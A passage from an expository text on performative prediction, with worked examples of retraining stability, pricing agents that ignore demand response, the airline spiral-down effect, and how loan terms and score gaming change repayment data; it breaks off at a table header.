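The bank meets the conditions. If its forecasts must be probabilities, θ is at most 0.5 and L_z is 1, so the bound on the distance is 2 × 1 × 0.2/2 = 0.2. The true distance is 0.083. But a lender cares about the loss, for which the corresponding bound is 2L_zε(L_θ + L_zε)/γ, where L_θ is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with θ. For the bank, L_θ is 2 and the bound is 0.44. This bound is true but useless, because the stable model's loss is only 0.004 above the optimum and even the worst permitted model's is only 0.067 above it.

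Miller and colleagues show that the distance bound can be just as uninformative in cases where it is needed. In their example, on which the bus operator is based, β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.8, which is below the threshold. Retraining is therefore guaranteed to reach the stable point, which here is no service. The distance bound is 1.6, but timetables range only from 0 to 1, so the bound excludes none of them.

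The operator's profit is (ε − 0.5)θ², so whether the stable point is a good result depends on whether ε exceeds 0.5. Retraining leads the operator to close the service, which is the best choice at ε = 0.4, where a full timetable loses money, but the worst at ε = 0.6. Miller and colleagues find this switch at γ/(2β), half the convergence threshold. Between that value and the threshold, retraining reliably maximises the performative risk in their example, and the shortfall grows without limit, with the square of the permitted range. To the accountant, the forecasts would seem to improve as the business shrinks, because predicted profit exceeds actual profit by 0.128 after the first cut and by 0.082 after the second.

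An agent whose retraining has settled can conclude that its profit is nearly as high as it could be only if L_zε/γ is small relative to the range of choices. The fitted model does not contain ε, which is a property of the market.

### Deploying after every sample or deploying rarely

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues distinguished two schedules for gradient descent. A greedy learner updates the model and deploys it again after every observation, while a lazy learner makes many updates between deployments.

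Suppose the bank in the coin example will see 10,000 applicants. A greedy bank deploys a new model after each applicant, 10,000 in all. A lazy bank could collect 2,500 applicants for each refit and deploy four new models. Ignoring sampling error, the fourth model would be within 0.0004 of the stable point, but an estimate from 2,500 applicants has a sampling error of about 0.009. A larger sample for each refit would therefore help more than a fifth round, which would gain almost nothing.

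Whether a greedy or lazy schedule is better depends on whether data or deployments are scarcer. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, argue that deployment is often the bottleneck. For example, a large social media platform may gather hundreds of thousands of observations a day but be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Lenders have another reason to use a lazy schedule, because a greedy learner needs the outcome of one deployment before it makes the next, and a loan may take years to repay.

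### Stable mixtures of models

All the guarantees so far require the market to respond gradually. Many decisions depend on a cutoff, where a tiny change in a score can change the outcome abruptly. This is why the traffic forecast for the bridge had no stable point, and refitting it to the latest day makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Even where a stable model must exist, finding it can be infeasible. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that the search is PPAD-hard once εβ/γ is appreciably above 1. This means it is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

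Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by letting the agent randomise. A mixture is a probability distribution over models, from which the agent draws one model to deploy. The mixture is stable if its average loss is no higher than that of any single fixed θ′ on the same pooled data:

average of Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ average of Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for every θ′,

with both averages taken over models θ drawn from the mixture.

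The method comes from online learning, where an algorithm chooses a model each round and then incurs a loss. Its regret is its total loss minus the total for the best single model in hindsight. For a no-regret algorithm, regret per round falls to zero even if an adversary picks each loss after seeing the model. This guarantee therefore also holds in a market, however abruptly the market responds to the model. If the agent runs such an algorithm for T rounds and then draws at random from the T models used, the mixture is stable to within the regret per round, on average over the sampled data. The proof does not require continuity or a limit on ε.

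Gradient descent with shrinking steps is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is convex. So is retraining when the loss is strongly convex, provided the agent refits to its whole history and not just the latest round. In the bridge example, this change alone is enough to make the forecasts settle. A forecaster who starts at 0 and then always publishes the average of all past outcomes announces 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. These forecasts approach 1/2, which is also the optimum.

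Randomising in this way can take many deployments. For a loss that is only convex, the error bound for gradient descent shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many models. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops* instead gives a method that uses each deployment to rule out part of the remaining parameter space, then computes the mixture's weights. With d parameters and a permitted error α, it needs roughly d log(1/α) deployments, and for small α no method can do much better in the worst case. If εβ/γ is at most 1, the agent can then replace the mixture with a single model, the average of its members, which is stable to within α. Unlike ordinary retraining, the method does not slow down as εβ/γ approaches 1.

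The guarantee still requires a convex loss. Farina and Perdomo construct a non-convex loss for which every mixture misses stability by at least a quarter. A neural network's loss is generally non-convex in its weights, so the guarantee does not automatically extend to neural networks.

When an economic agent uses a stable mixture, no single price or lending rule would have done better on the data that the agent's own choices produced. As with a single stable model, another rule might still do better on the data it would itself produce. The definition also assumes that people respond to the model actually drawn. If a shop draws its price at random each week, customers may wait for a low price, and then a week's sales depend on the whole mixture. *The Stability of Online Algorithms* extends the result to data that depend on the entire history of deployments, but it still compares the agent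 only with fixed models on the data that occurred.

Every stable model is also a stable mixture with one member, so stable mixtures can be just as bad. If the bus operator used gradient descent with shrinking steps, its regret per round would fall to zero as guaranteed, but it would slowly wind the service down.

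## What does a pricing objective mean when prices change demand?

A seller's profit on a product is the margin (the price minus the unit cost) multiplied by the number of units sold. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, 2026) defines the pricing loss as the negative of this profit, summed over all products. The formula does not specify how sales change when the seller considers a different margin, and Hamaguchi and colleagues warn against the coffee seller's mistake of overlooking the sales lost at a higher price.

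### One market, three outcomes

Suppose a workshop makes garden chairs for 10 euros each. At a price of p euros it sells 100 − 2p chairs a week, so each extra euro loses two sales, and at 50 euros nobody buys. (The figures are an illustration.)

If the workshop accounts for how demand responds to price, its weekly profit is (p − 10)(100 − 2p). The slope of this profit is 120 − 4p, which is zero at a price of 30 euros, the performative optimum. At that price, the workshop sells 40 chairs and earns 800 euros a week.

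A pricing agent might assume that sales stay fixed when it changes the price. At 30 euros it sees 40 sales and calculates that raising the price by one euro will earn it 40 more euros. In fact the workshop would sell 38 chairs at 31 euros and earn 798 euros. The agent will calculate that a higher price is better whenever it sells anything, so it settles only at 50 euros, where nothing sells. There it calculates that every price would earn the same, because any margin times zero sales is zero.

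An agent that fully re-optimises each week jumps to 50 euros after the first week. Gradient steps take longer and may look successful at first. If the agent starts at 20 euros and adds 10 cents for every chair sold that week, the price rises to 26, 30.80, 34.64 and 37.71 euros. Weekly profit rises from 600 to 768 and 799 euros after the first two changes, so an owner who reviewed the agent then would probably keep it, but profit falls to 757 and 681 euros after the next two.

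A price cap of 40 euros would stop the climb earlier, and the agent would settle at 40, sell 20 chairs and earn 600 euros. The cap would then determine the stable price, and the sales data would matter only in showing that some chairs still sell.

The workshop could also decide how many chairs to make and let the price fall until they all sell. To sell q chairs it must charge 50 − q/2, so profit is q(40 − q/2), which is highest at 40 chairs. The price is then 30 and the profit 800, as before. Each price goes with exactly one quantity, so the workshop has the same options whether it chooses the price or the quantity.

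An agent that holds the price fixed while it varies the quantity behaves very differently from one that holds sales fixed. At a price of 30, another chair appears to add 20 euros of profit. In fact the extra chair lowers the price of all the chairs by 50 cents, and profit falls to 799.50. The agent keeps expanding as long as the price is above cost. If it adds one chair for each euro of margin, output goes from 40 to 60, 70 and 75, and approaches 80 chairs at a price of 10, with no profit. This is how a price taker behaves, and it would be right for one small workshop among hundreds. (Buyers are best off at this price, but a profit objective doesn't count their gain.)

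An agent that fully re-optimised each week would not even settle there. If it sees a price of 30, it makes 100 chairs, the most the market could absorb, and has to give them away at a loss of 1,000 euros. The next week it makes none. Buyers would then pay 50 for a first chair, so the agent makes 100 again.

| What the agent does | Price | Sales | Weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the response of demand | 30 | 40 | 800 |
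| Holds sales fixed and varies the price | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Holds the price fixed and varies the quantity | 10 | 80 | 0 |

The two frozen-market agents also evaluate the same change differently. Suppose the workshop sells 40 chairs at 30 euros each and would sell 60 at 20 euros. The agent that holds sales at 40 calculates that the change would cut profit to 400 euros, while the agent that holds the price at 30 euros calculates that it would raise profit to 1,200 euros. The workshop would actually earn 600 euros.

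In the notation of performative prediction, θ can be the price, with sales as the data, or the quantity, with the price as the data. The performative risk is the same either way, because it includes the data's response to the decision. Risk(θ, D(φ)) evaluates one decision on the data produced by another, so it depends on which variable is treated as the decision and which as the data. The goal of maximising profit therefore determines one optimum in this market, but it doesn't determine a stable point until somebody states what the agent should treat as fixed.

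### Why the stable choice is twice the optimal one

The chair market has the same form of loss, zθ, that Izzo and colleagues used for the trader whose retraining never settled. When z averages a₁θ + a₀, the trader's stable position is −a₀/a₁, which is twice the best position.

To apply this to prices, let θ be the margin and z be minus the number of chairs sold. The average of z is then 2θ − 80, so the optimal margin is 20 and the stable margin is 40. For the agent that chooses quantities, θ is the number of chairs and z is minus the margin, or θ/2 − 40. The optimum is then 40 chairs and the stable point is 80. Both frozen-market agents end at twice the optimum, which makes the price far too high when the agent chooses the margin and far too low when it chooses the quantity.

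With a positive unit cost, the stable margin is twice the optimal margin, but the stable price of 50 is less than twice the optimal price of 30. If the chairs cost nothing to make, profit equals revenue and the margin equals the price, so the stable price of 50 is twice the optimal price of 25.

The factor of two arises because average profit is a parabola in θ. It is zero at θ = 0 and again at the stable point, where the average of z is zero, and it peaks halfway between them. So a seller who reaches the stable point earns zero profit on average.

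This holds only if demand is a straight line. If each extra euro instead loses the same percentage of the remaining customers, sales never reach zero, so an agent that treats sales as fixed when it sets its price has no stable price. It would keep raising the price until something outside the calculation stopped it.

### Why the distance bound does not apply

Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between a stable point and an optimum by 2L_zε/γ, but this bound cannot rule out such a result. When sales are fixed, profit is linear in price, so the curvature γ is zero and the bound would require dividing by zero.

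The proof of the bound fails at its first step, the claim that leaving the stable point must raise the risk on the existing data. On the data from a price of 50, moving to 30 leaves the risk unchanged, because there are no sales and both prices earn nothing. Steering then improves profit by 800 euros, and no loss from learning offsets this gain, however far apart the two prices are.

The seller could supply the missing curvature by subtracting a quadratic penalty, the square of the margin, from its profit. If it sees s sales, the best margin is then s/2, and the stable margin is 20, which gives the optimal price of 30. As with the trader's penalty, this works only because the penalty happens to match the demand slope of two chairs per euro. With half the penalty, the stable price would be 36.67. To choose the right penalty, the seller would have to know how demand responds to price, which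 the frozen-market objective leaves out.

Full retraining does not converge even with the matching penalty. With ε = 2, β = 1 and γ = 2, εβ/γ is exactly 1, the value at which the convergence guarantee fails. An agent that starts at 20 euros alternates between 20 and 40 euros. Small gradient steps would converge to 30 euros.

### Fitting a demand model and then optimising it

Few sellers believe that price has no effect on sales. Sellers usually fit a demand model to past records and then choose the price that is best under that model. The agent that holds sales fixed also has a demand model, a flat line whose height is the only thing the data can change.

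*Solving Data-Driven Newsvendor Pricing Problems with Decision-Dependent Effect* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) studies a retailer who must choose a price and order stock before demand is known. A common method averages the profit formula over past demand figures, even though those figures were recorded at other prices. Fitting a demand curve first is better in principle, but if true demand is complex, the curve will have large errors. Optimisation can amplify these errors, partly because it tends to pick prices where the curve overestimates demand.

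Liu and Zhang instead weight past demand figures by how closely their circumstances, including the price, resemble the current ones. They then improve the decision step by step, using the average slope of the cost with each demand figure held fixed. The slope with respect to price is minus the number of units sold, so in the chair example this method would move the price towards 50 unless something else, such as a cost of changing prices, prevented this. A seller can therefore forecast demand correctly at every price and still make the frozen-market error when calculating whether to raise or lower the price.

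The accuracy of a seller's demand forecasts also depends on which prices it has tried. *Decision-Dependent Distributionally Robust Optimization with Application to Dynamic Pricing* (Qu, Jia and You, 2025) bounds the error of forecasts that fill in between those prices. Part of the bound shrinks as sales records accumulate at each price. The rest is proportional to the largest gap between a permitted price and the nearest one tried, and more records at the old prices don't reduce it. A workshop that has always charged 30, and expects the same sales at other prices, will be wrong by 40 chairs at a price of 10 or 50, however long it keeps records. If it had also tried 20 and 40, and forecast using sales at the nearest price tried, its largest error would be 20 chairs.

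### The spiral-down effect in airline seats

Airlines update their demand models after every flight. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) gives conditions under which these updates reduce revenue. In the simplest case, an airline sells identical seats at a high and a low fare. It chooses a protection level, the number of seats it keeps for passengers who pay the high fare, and stops selling low-fare tickets when only that many seats remain.

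Littlewood's rule, from 1972, is a standard formula for the protection level. One more protected seat earns the high fare only if high-fare demand exceeds the seats already protected, while a low-fare sale is certain. The airline should therefore keep protecting seats until the probability of this excess demand falls to the low fare divided by the high fare. With fares of 400 and 100 euros, that probability is one quarter.

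The rule is correct if every passenger wants only one of the two fares and the low-fare passengers book first. But some passengers are flexible, and will pay the high fare only if they can't get the low one. The airline then draws the wrong conclusions from its records.

1. The airline estimates high-fare demand from past high-fare sales and sets the protection level by Littlewood's rule.
2. Flexible passengers buy low-fare tickets while these last, so high-fare sales understate how many people would have paid the high fare.
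3. The airline records those sales as high-fare demand, and its estimate falls.
4. The rule now protects fewer seats. More low-fare tickets go on sale, and high-fare sales fall again.

*The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009), a student thesis that follows the 2006 article, works through an example. A plane has 60 seats, 50 flexible passengers book every flight, and the fares are 400 and 100 euros. The airline starts with the best possible policy, protecting all 60 seats for the high fare, so everyone pays 400. For each later flight it protects the smallest number of seats that would have covered high-fare sales on at least three quarters of past flights.

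| Flights | Seats protected | High-fare sales | Revenue per flight (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 20,000 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 17,000 |
| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 14,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 8,000 |
| 257–1,024 | 10 | 0 | 5,000 |

From flight 1,025, the airline protects no seats. By then, revenue has long been at its minimum, a quarter of its starting level, although every passenger would still pay 400. Each drop comes when the latest sales figure makes up three quarters of the record, so each level lasts about four times as long as the one before. Revenue would reach that minimum in less than nine months on a daily flight and almost five years on a weekly one, a decline slow enough that managers could mistakenly blame the economy.

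Here θ is the protection level, and the data are recorded high-fare sales. Protecting no seats is performatively stable, because the airline forecasts no high-fare demand and sees none. As with the bus operator, the stable point is also the worst one, and comparing forecasts with records would reveal no error. The airline in the example records everyone who wants to book, so missing data do not cause the problem.

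Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), in an earlier conference paper with the same title, separate the harm done by the wrong model from the harm done by updating it. In their simulation, a plane has 100 seats, the low fare is 70 per cent of the high one, and only a third of the passengers are flexible. The best protection level is 95. The manager's original model, which has no flexible passengers, gives 70, which is a limited mistake. But when the manager begins by protecting all 100 seats and updates the level from observed sales, the level falls over many flights to the worst possible value.

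The same error can also drive the protection level up. Eijken reports a second result from the 2006 article, for the case where all passengers are flexible and outnumber the seats. If the airline also counts the people it turns away, it records more high-fare demand on every flight than the number of seats it protected, so it raises the level until everyone on board pays the high fare. This is the best policy, but the airline reached it by luck with a wrong model and can't tell that from its forecasts.

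None of these examples uses an airline's own accounts, so they show how the decline can happen but not how much it has cost. Kleywegt and colleagues call their model stylised but add that some practitioners already knew of the effect. The obvious remedy of adjusting the rule to allow for passengers switching between fares reduced the decline in Eijken's simulations but did not eliminate it.

### When a wrong line finds the right price

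A seller with the wrong demand model can still arrive at the best price. Besbes and Zeevi (2015), in *On the (Surprising) Sufficiency of Linear Models for Dynamic Pricing*, prove that this can happen when the seller fits a straight line to curved demand.

Their positive result depends on the data being able to change both the height and the slope of the line. In the chair example, suppose the owner is convinced that 120 chairs would sell at cost, when the true figure is 80. Each week the owner draws a line from that point through the latest sales figure and charges the price that would maximise profit if the line were correct. Starting at the optimal price of 30, the owner moves to 25, 22.86 and 21.74, and eventually settles at 20. At that price the workshop sells 60 chairs, exactly as the line predicts, and earns 600 euros instead of the 800 it would earn at 30.

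If the owner is convinced that only 40 chairs would sell at cost, the line fits its own data only at a price of 40. But from any nearby price, the weekly price changes grow, and if prices must stay between 35 and 50, the owner eventually alternates between those two limits. Besbes and Zeevi point out that such a seller might conclude that customers keep changing, even though demand is steady and the model causes the price swings.

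To estimate the slope from the data as well, the seller needs sales at two different prices. In the policy that Besbes and Zeevi analyse, the seller charges one price for a period, then a slightly different price for another period of the same length. The seller fits a line to only these two sets of sales, moves to the price that would be optimal under that line, and repeats.

Suppose average demand at price p is proportional to e^(−0.5p) and there are no costs, so the best price is 2. Near the current price, the fitted line has almost the same height and slope as the true curve. Maximising revenue along that line gives a new price of about p/2 + 1. A seller who begins at 4.5 therefore moves to 3.25, 2.63, 2.31 and 2.16, halving the distance to 2 each time. The line remains badly wrong far from the current price, but the seller never moves that far in one step.

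The limit is the true optimum. If λ(p) is average demand at price p and λ′(p) is its slope, a slight price increase changes revenue at the rate λ(p) + pλ′(p). The first term is the gain on existing sales, which belongs to learning, and the second is the revenue lost with departing customers, which belongs to steering. A flat line leaves out the second term. A line fitted to two nearby prices gets both terms approximately right, so a seller who follows it keeps the price unchanged only where true revenue has a slope of zero.

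The convergence theorem requires true revenue to have a single peak and the demand curve not to bend too sharply. Specifically, ½λ|λ″|/(λ′)² must be below 1 at every permitted price, where λ″ is the rate at which the slope changes. For the exponential curve this quantity is one half, which is why the distance halves. For an S-shaped logit curve, which gives the share of customers who buy, the condition holds if that share stays below three quarters. The theorem also requires the gap between the two trial prices to shrink to zero, but slowly enough for the difference in sales to be distinguishable from random variation.

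With a suitable schedule, total lost revenue over T periods grows no faster than (log T)²√T, so the average loss per period goes to zero. Besbes and Zeevi compare this with a proof by Harrison and colleagues that no policy can guarantee growth slower than √T, even for a seller who knows that demand is a straight line. By this measure, a seller who assumes the wrong shape for demand loses almost no extra revenue in the long run, though the theorem does not specify the constant in front of the bound.

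In their simulations over a shorter horizon, the seller fitted straight lines to 500 randomly drawn demand curves of each type. After 1,000 periods, the policy had earned 87 to 95 per cent of the best possible revenue when demand was linear and the straight-line model was therefore correct, depending on the noise and the size of the price trials. It earned 89 to 97 per cent for exponential curves and 80 to 96 per cent for logit curves. Most of the loss therefore comes from having to learn about demand, which a seller with the correct model must also do.

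It matters that the seller in the theorem discards old data after each round. When Besbes and Zeevi let the seller fit the line to the entire history, with the same exponential demand and a first price of 4.5, the estimates after 10,000 periods clustered around 2.75 instead of 2. Revenue at that price is about 5 per cent below the maximum. The estimates stay too high because early sales at high prices, where the demand curve is flatter, still affect the slope of the fitted line. Refitting to the whole history helped the traffic forecaster to settle, but it makes this seller's bad first guess keep affecting later prices.

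Trials at fixed prices have a similar defect. If the seller tested only prices of 1 and 5, the line through the two averages would give 2.81 as the best price, however many customers took part. Besbes and Zeevi conclude that, to work despite a wrong model, a policy seems to need a flexible enough model and estimates based on observations around the price that currently looks best.

The airline has neither. Its model can represent any distribution of high-fare demand, so it is far more flexible than a straight line, but it doesn't describe how recorded demand changes with the protection level. The airline also pools data from all past flights, regardless of their protection levels. The seller in the theorem has other advantages that no choice of model can supply: customers respond within the period, the demand curve never shifts, and no rival reacts to the price.

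In Eijken's example, a small trial would expose the error. If the airline protected 40 seats on some flights and 42 on others, it would record 30 and 32 high-fare sales. The airline could then see that each extra protected seat turns a 100-euro sale into a 400-euro one, and that it should protect more seats.

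## What does a lending objective mean when loan terms change repayment?

A workshop that sells a chair gets its money the same day. A lender hands over the money first and earns its margin only if the borrower repays months or years later, which depends partly on the terms of the loan. A higher interest rate can therefore drive customers away, as a higher price did for the workshop, but it can also cause a borrower who would otherwise have repaid to default.

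Loan terms affect the lender's data through four channels. A higher rate makes repayment harder, or less worthwhile, for the same borrower (burden). The rate also changes who applies (selection). Applicants who know or guess how the lender scores them can alter the facts that go into the score (gaming). Finally, the lender observes whether a borrower repays only if it approves the loan (missing outcomes).

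In the notation of performative prediction, θ now covers both the interest rate and the approval rule, and D(θ) combines all four effects. A lender could predict the combined effect well and still not know whether a lower rate would help its existing borrowers repay or only attract different ones.

### Default that rises with the rate

Suppose a lender makes one-year loans, pays nothing for its funds and loses the whole sum when a borrower defaults. At an interest rate r, the probability of default is 0.02 + 0.7r, so each extra percentage point of interest adds 0.7 of a point to the default rate. (The figures are an illustration.) If d is the probability of default, the profit on each dollar lent is

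(1 − d)(1 + r) − 1,

which is the average repayment minus the dollar.

The lender has always charged 10 per cent interest. At that rate, 9 per cent of its loans default, and it earns 0.1 cent per dollar lent. If default stayed at 9 per cent, a rate of 30 per cent would earn 0.91 × 1.30 − 1, or 18.3 cents. But default rises to 23 per cent at the new rate, so the profit is 0.77 × 1.30 − 1, which is again 0.1 cent. The loss from steering cancels the 18.2-cent gain expected from learning.

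When the lender accounts for the effect of its rate r on repayment, its profit per dollar lent is −0.02 + 0.28r − 0.7r². Profit is highest at a rate of 20 per cent, where 16 per cent of borrowers default and the lender earns 0.8 cent per dollar. A lender with a frozen-market objective would keep raising the rate, as the workshop's pricing agent kept raising the price of its chairs. If the law capped rates at 36 per cent, this lender would charge the maximum and lose about a cent per dollar.

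A credit cooperative might aim only to cover its losses. If it expects a share d of borrowers to default, it breaks even at a rate of d/(1 − d), which is 9.9 per cent when 9 per cent default. But changing the rate changes the share who default, so the cooperative needs a rate that covers the defaults that occur at that rate. Setting the profit formula to zero gives two break-even rates, about 9.3 and 30.7 per cent.

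When the cooperative charges 9.3 per cent interest, it forecasts that 8.5 per cent of borrowers will default, and 8.5 per cent do. When it charges 30.7 per cent, it forecasts a default rate of 23.5 per cent, and that forecast is also correct. An auditor comparing forecasts with outcomes would find no fault at either rate, though borrowers at the higher rate pay more than three times as much interest and are almost three times as likely to default. If the loss is the squared gap between the rate charged and the rate that would have covered the defaults, it is zero at both rates. Both rates are then performatively optimal as well as stable, so minimising the loss gives no reason to prefer either.

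Retraining favours one of them. Suppose that each year the cooperative sets the rate that would have covered last year's defaults. A rate that starts at 20 per cent falls to 19.0, 18.1 and 17.2 per cent and gradually approaches 9.3. A rate that starts at 32 per cent rises slowly at first, to 32.3, 32.6 and 33.0, but reaches 42 per cent after ten updates and 82 per cent after fourteen. The next update would set it at 144 per cent, at which everybody defaults.

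The difference comes from how strongly this year's rate affects next year's. Near either self-consistent rate, an extra point of interest now raises next year's rate by 0.7/(1 − d)² points. That factor is 0.84 at 9.3 per cent, so small deviations from that rate shrink, and 1.20 at 30.7 per cent, so they grow. With the same rule, the same borrowers and correct records, a cooperative that starts below 30.7 per cent ends at 9.3 per cent, while one that starts above it prices itself out of the market.

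### Who applies and who struggles to repay

The formula 0.02 + 0.7r does not explain why default rises. In *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (1981), Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss gave an explanation based on selection. Suppose every borrower needs 100 dollars for a project. Half have a safe project that always returns 120 dollars. The other half have a risky project that returns 150 dollars with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, so its average return is also 120 dollars. The lender can't tell the two kinds of borrower apart and recovers nothing from a failed project.

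At 15 per cent interest, both kinds of borrower gain from a loan, and 10 per cent of the loans default. At 25 per cent, the safe borrowers would owe 125 dollars on a project that returns 120, so they don't apply. The risky borrowers still do, because they keep 25 dollars if the project succeeds and lose nothing if it fails. The default rate doubles to 20 per cent, although the projects themselves haven't changed.

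This result depends on the borrower losing little from failure. Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, show that if default leaves a borrower worse off than repaying the loan would have, a higher rate instead drives away the riskier borrowers first, leaving a safer pool.

Stiglitz and Weiss used the argument to explain why lenders turn away people who are willing to pay more. In most markets, unsatisfied buyers bid up the price. But in the loan example, profit per dollar peaks at an interest rate of 20 per cent. If more people want loans at that rate than the lender can fund, it rations credit rather than raising the rate to 25 per cent, because default would rise to 19.5 per cent and profit would fall to 0.6 cent. A lender that assumed default would stay at 16 per cent would accept the higher rate and expect to earn 5 cents.

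The lender can find its best rate for new loans without knowing whether burden or selection causes the extra defaults, but it has to know this when it changes the rate on existing loans. Suppose it cuts the rate from 30 to 20 per cent for people who have already borrowed. If burden explains the whole increase in default, their default rate falls from 23 to 16 per cent. If selection explains it, they still default at 23 per cent and the lender earns less interest.

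Karlan and Zinman separated the two with an experiment at a South African lender that made small, unsecured loans, mostly for four months and typically at 200 per cent a year. In 2003 the lender wrote to 57,533 former clients with good repayment records and offered each a randomly chosen interest rate. If a client applied and a loan officer approved the loan, software then revealed the contract rate, which was lower than the offer in 41 per cent of cases. After the paperwork was done, some clients also learned that they would keep their low rate on any further loans for a year, provided they stayed in good standing.

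Some borrowers had accepted different offers but ended up with the same contract, so any difference in their repayment must come from selection. Others had accepted the same offer and then received different terms, so comparing their repayment isolates the effect of the terms. The surprises seem to have worked as intended, since no approved client withdrew before taking out the loan.

Of the clients who received a letter, 5,028 applied and 4,348 borrowed. The promise of cheaper future loans reduced default by 13 to 21 per cent of its average level, depending on the measure. The rate on the current loan had much less effect. Only one of Karlan and Zinman's eight estimates of this effect was marginally significant, and it implied that cutting the monthly rate by one percentage point would reduce the time borrowers spent in arrears by about 3 per cent. All the selection estimates pointed towards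 more default at higher offered rates, but none was statistically significant.

This is good evidence that loan terms affect repayment, but weak evidence against selection. The lender already knew these clients, so it had less to learn about them than about strangers. It also wrote to strangers, but almost none replied. A high offer may also attract people who are riskier but plan to try harder to repay, in which case the two kinds of selection would cancel out.

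The estimates also suggest that the worked example exaggerates the response. If we add the estimates for the offer and the contract rate, an extra percentage point of monthly interest goes with a rise of roughly 0.8 percentage points in the share of accounts in collection. Over four months, that extra interest costs the borrower between 2.5 and 4 per cent of the loan, depending on how the lender charges it. The slope is therefore about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.7 in the example.

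A frozen-market objective would have missed the one lever that clearly worked. With repayment held fixed, a promise of cheaper loans next year can only reduce income, so an agent with that objective would never make one. The benefit comes entirely from steering. (Lower default does not by itself establish that the discount paid for itself, since the lender also gave up interest on later loans.)

### Applicants who learn the score

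Many lenders in Africa now score applicants by how they use their phones. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) studies how people game such scores. The press reported that one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules and took 30,000 dollars in a day. By one estimate, 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had a "digital credit" loan outstanding at the time of the study.

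In the experiment, 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to the income, intelligence or phone activity predicted from these records. The experiment therefore provides evidence about gaming but not about repayment.

The researchers first measured how easily people could change each behaviour, by paying them at random for single actions such as sending texts. Each extra US cent per text led people to send about 24 more texts a week, although this estimate is imprecise. The same incentive for calling different people during working hours raised the number of people called by only half a person.

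They then compared two scoring rules. The standard rule best fit behaviour recorded when nobody had a reason to change it. For income, it added 0.63 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. For the robust rule, they used the measured responses to predict how people would behave once the rule was in force, and chose the weights that would fit best then. The robust rule is therefore an estimate of the performative optimum. It kept most of the weight on calls but cut the deduction for texts to 0.11 cents, because people can easily send fewer of them.

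| Average error over all predicted traits | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody paid to change behaviour | $3.70 | $3.75 |
| People know the prize but not the formula | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| People see the formula | $4.93 | $4.31 |

As in the coin example, the rule that looks better on undisturbed data does worse once people respond. A later version of the paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), reports that revealing the formula worsened the standard rule's performance by 23 per cent and the robust rule's by 9.3 per cent.

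The gains are real, but the rules predicted income poorly. Phone use explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in income, and the average error was larger than the average weekly payment of about 3 dollars. People who knew only that the app rewarded high earners tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the formula rewarded, though these changes were too noisy to be sure of. Secrecy can evidently limit gaming for a while. But Björkegren and colleagues also found that people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change their behaviour twice as easily as those at the 10th, so once the formula leaks, some of the money goes to people because they are good at gaming it.

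The model assumes that changing a behaviour does not change the trait it predicts. That is reasonable when the behaviour is texting and the trait is income, but less so when an applicant pays off a credit card to improve a score, because having less debt may make them more likely to repay. A lender that discounted every feature applicants can change would also discourage the changes that make loans safer.

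Few lenders could run a 16-week experiment before setting a score. In an appendix published in August 2026, Björkegren and colleagues (2026) test a cheaper method, asking people how they would respond to hypothetical payments. For the income rule, their model predicts an error of $3.88 for the standard version when people see the formula, $3.64 for a robust version based on the survey and $3.59 for one based on the experiment. If the model is right, a survey would provide most of the improvement, but nobody has yet observed how people behave under the survey-based rule.

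A lender might also mislead applicants by publishing one model and using another. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues consider a lender that does this but, because it worries about its reputation, includes a penalty for deception in its objective. They conclude that this self-restraint is not enough to protect applicants.

### Loans that were never made

A rejected applicant leaves no repayment record. The South African lender normally turned down half of its new applicants, and even in the experiment it had repayment records for only 4,348 of the people it had written to.

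Suppose a lender charges 10 per cent interest, so that it breaks even on any group with a default rate of 9.1 per cent. Salaried applicants default 5 per cent of the time. The lender rejects all self-employed applicants because it believes they default 20 per cent of the time, although the true figure is 8 per cent. Each year it refits its model to its loans, which all went to salaried borrowers, and its forecasts for those borrowers prove correct. Retraining doesn't change its belief about the self-employed because it has no repayment data on them.

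If the lender instead believed that self-employed applicants defaulted 5 per cent of the time when the true figure was 20 per cent, it would lend to them, soon see the losses and correct its estimate. Retraining therefore corrects excessive optimism but not excessive pessimism, so a lender that relies on it will tend to make too few loans.

The lender could test its belief by lending 1,000 dollars to each of 100 self-employed applicants. If its belief were right, it would lose 12,000 dollars. At the true default rate it would earn 1,200 dollars, and if 5,000 such people applied every year, it could then earn 60,000 dollars a year by lending to all of them. An objective that covers only this year's expected profit under current beliefs includes the 12,000-dollar loss but not the value of learning the true default rate.

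### Accuracy, profit and the borrower

So far the lender's objective has been to make a profit or cover its costs. It could instead be to predict default accurately, which is what most credit-scoring models are trained to do, or it could depend on the loan's effect on the borrower.

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), by Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean and colleagues, measures the effect on borrowers by the change in their credit scores. In its simulation, based on American credit-score data from 2003, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes away 150. A borrower's score therefore rises on average if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. Applying these values to the loan example gives the last column below.

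| Interest rate | Default rate | Lender's profit per $100 | Squared loss of a correct default forecast | Average change in credit score |
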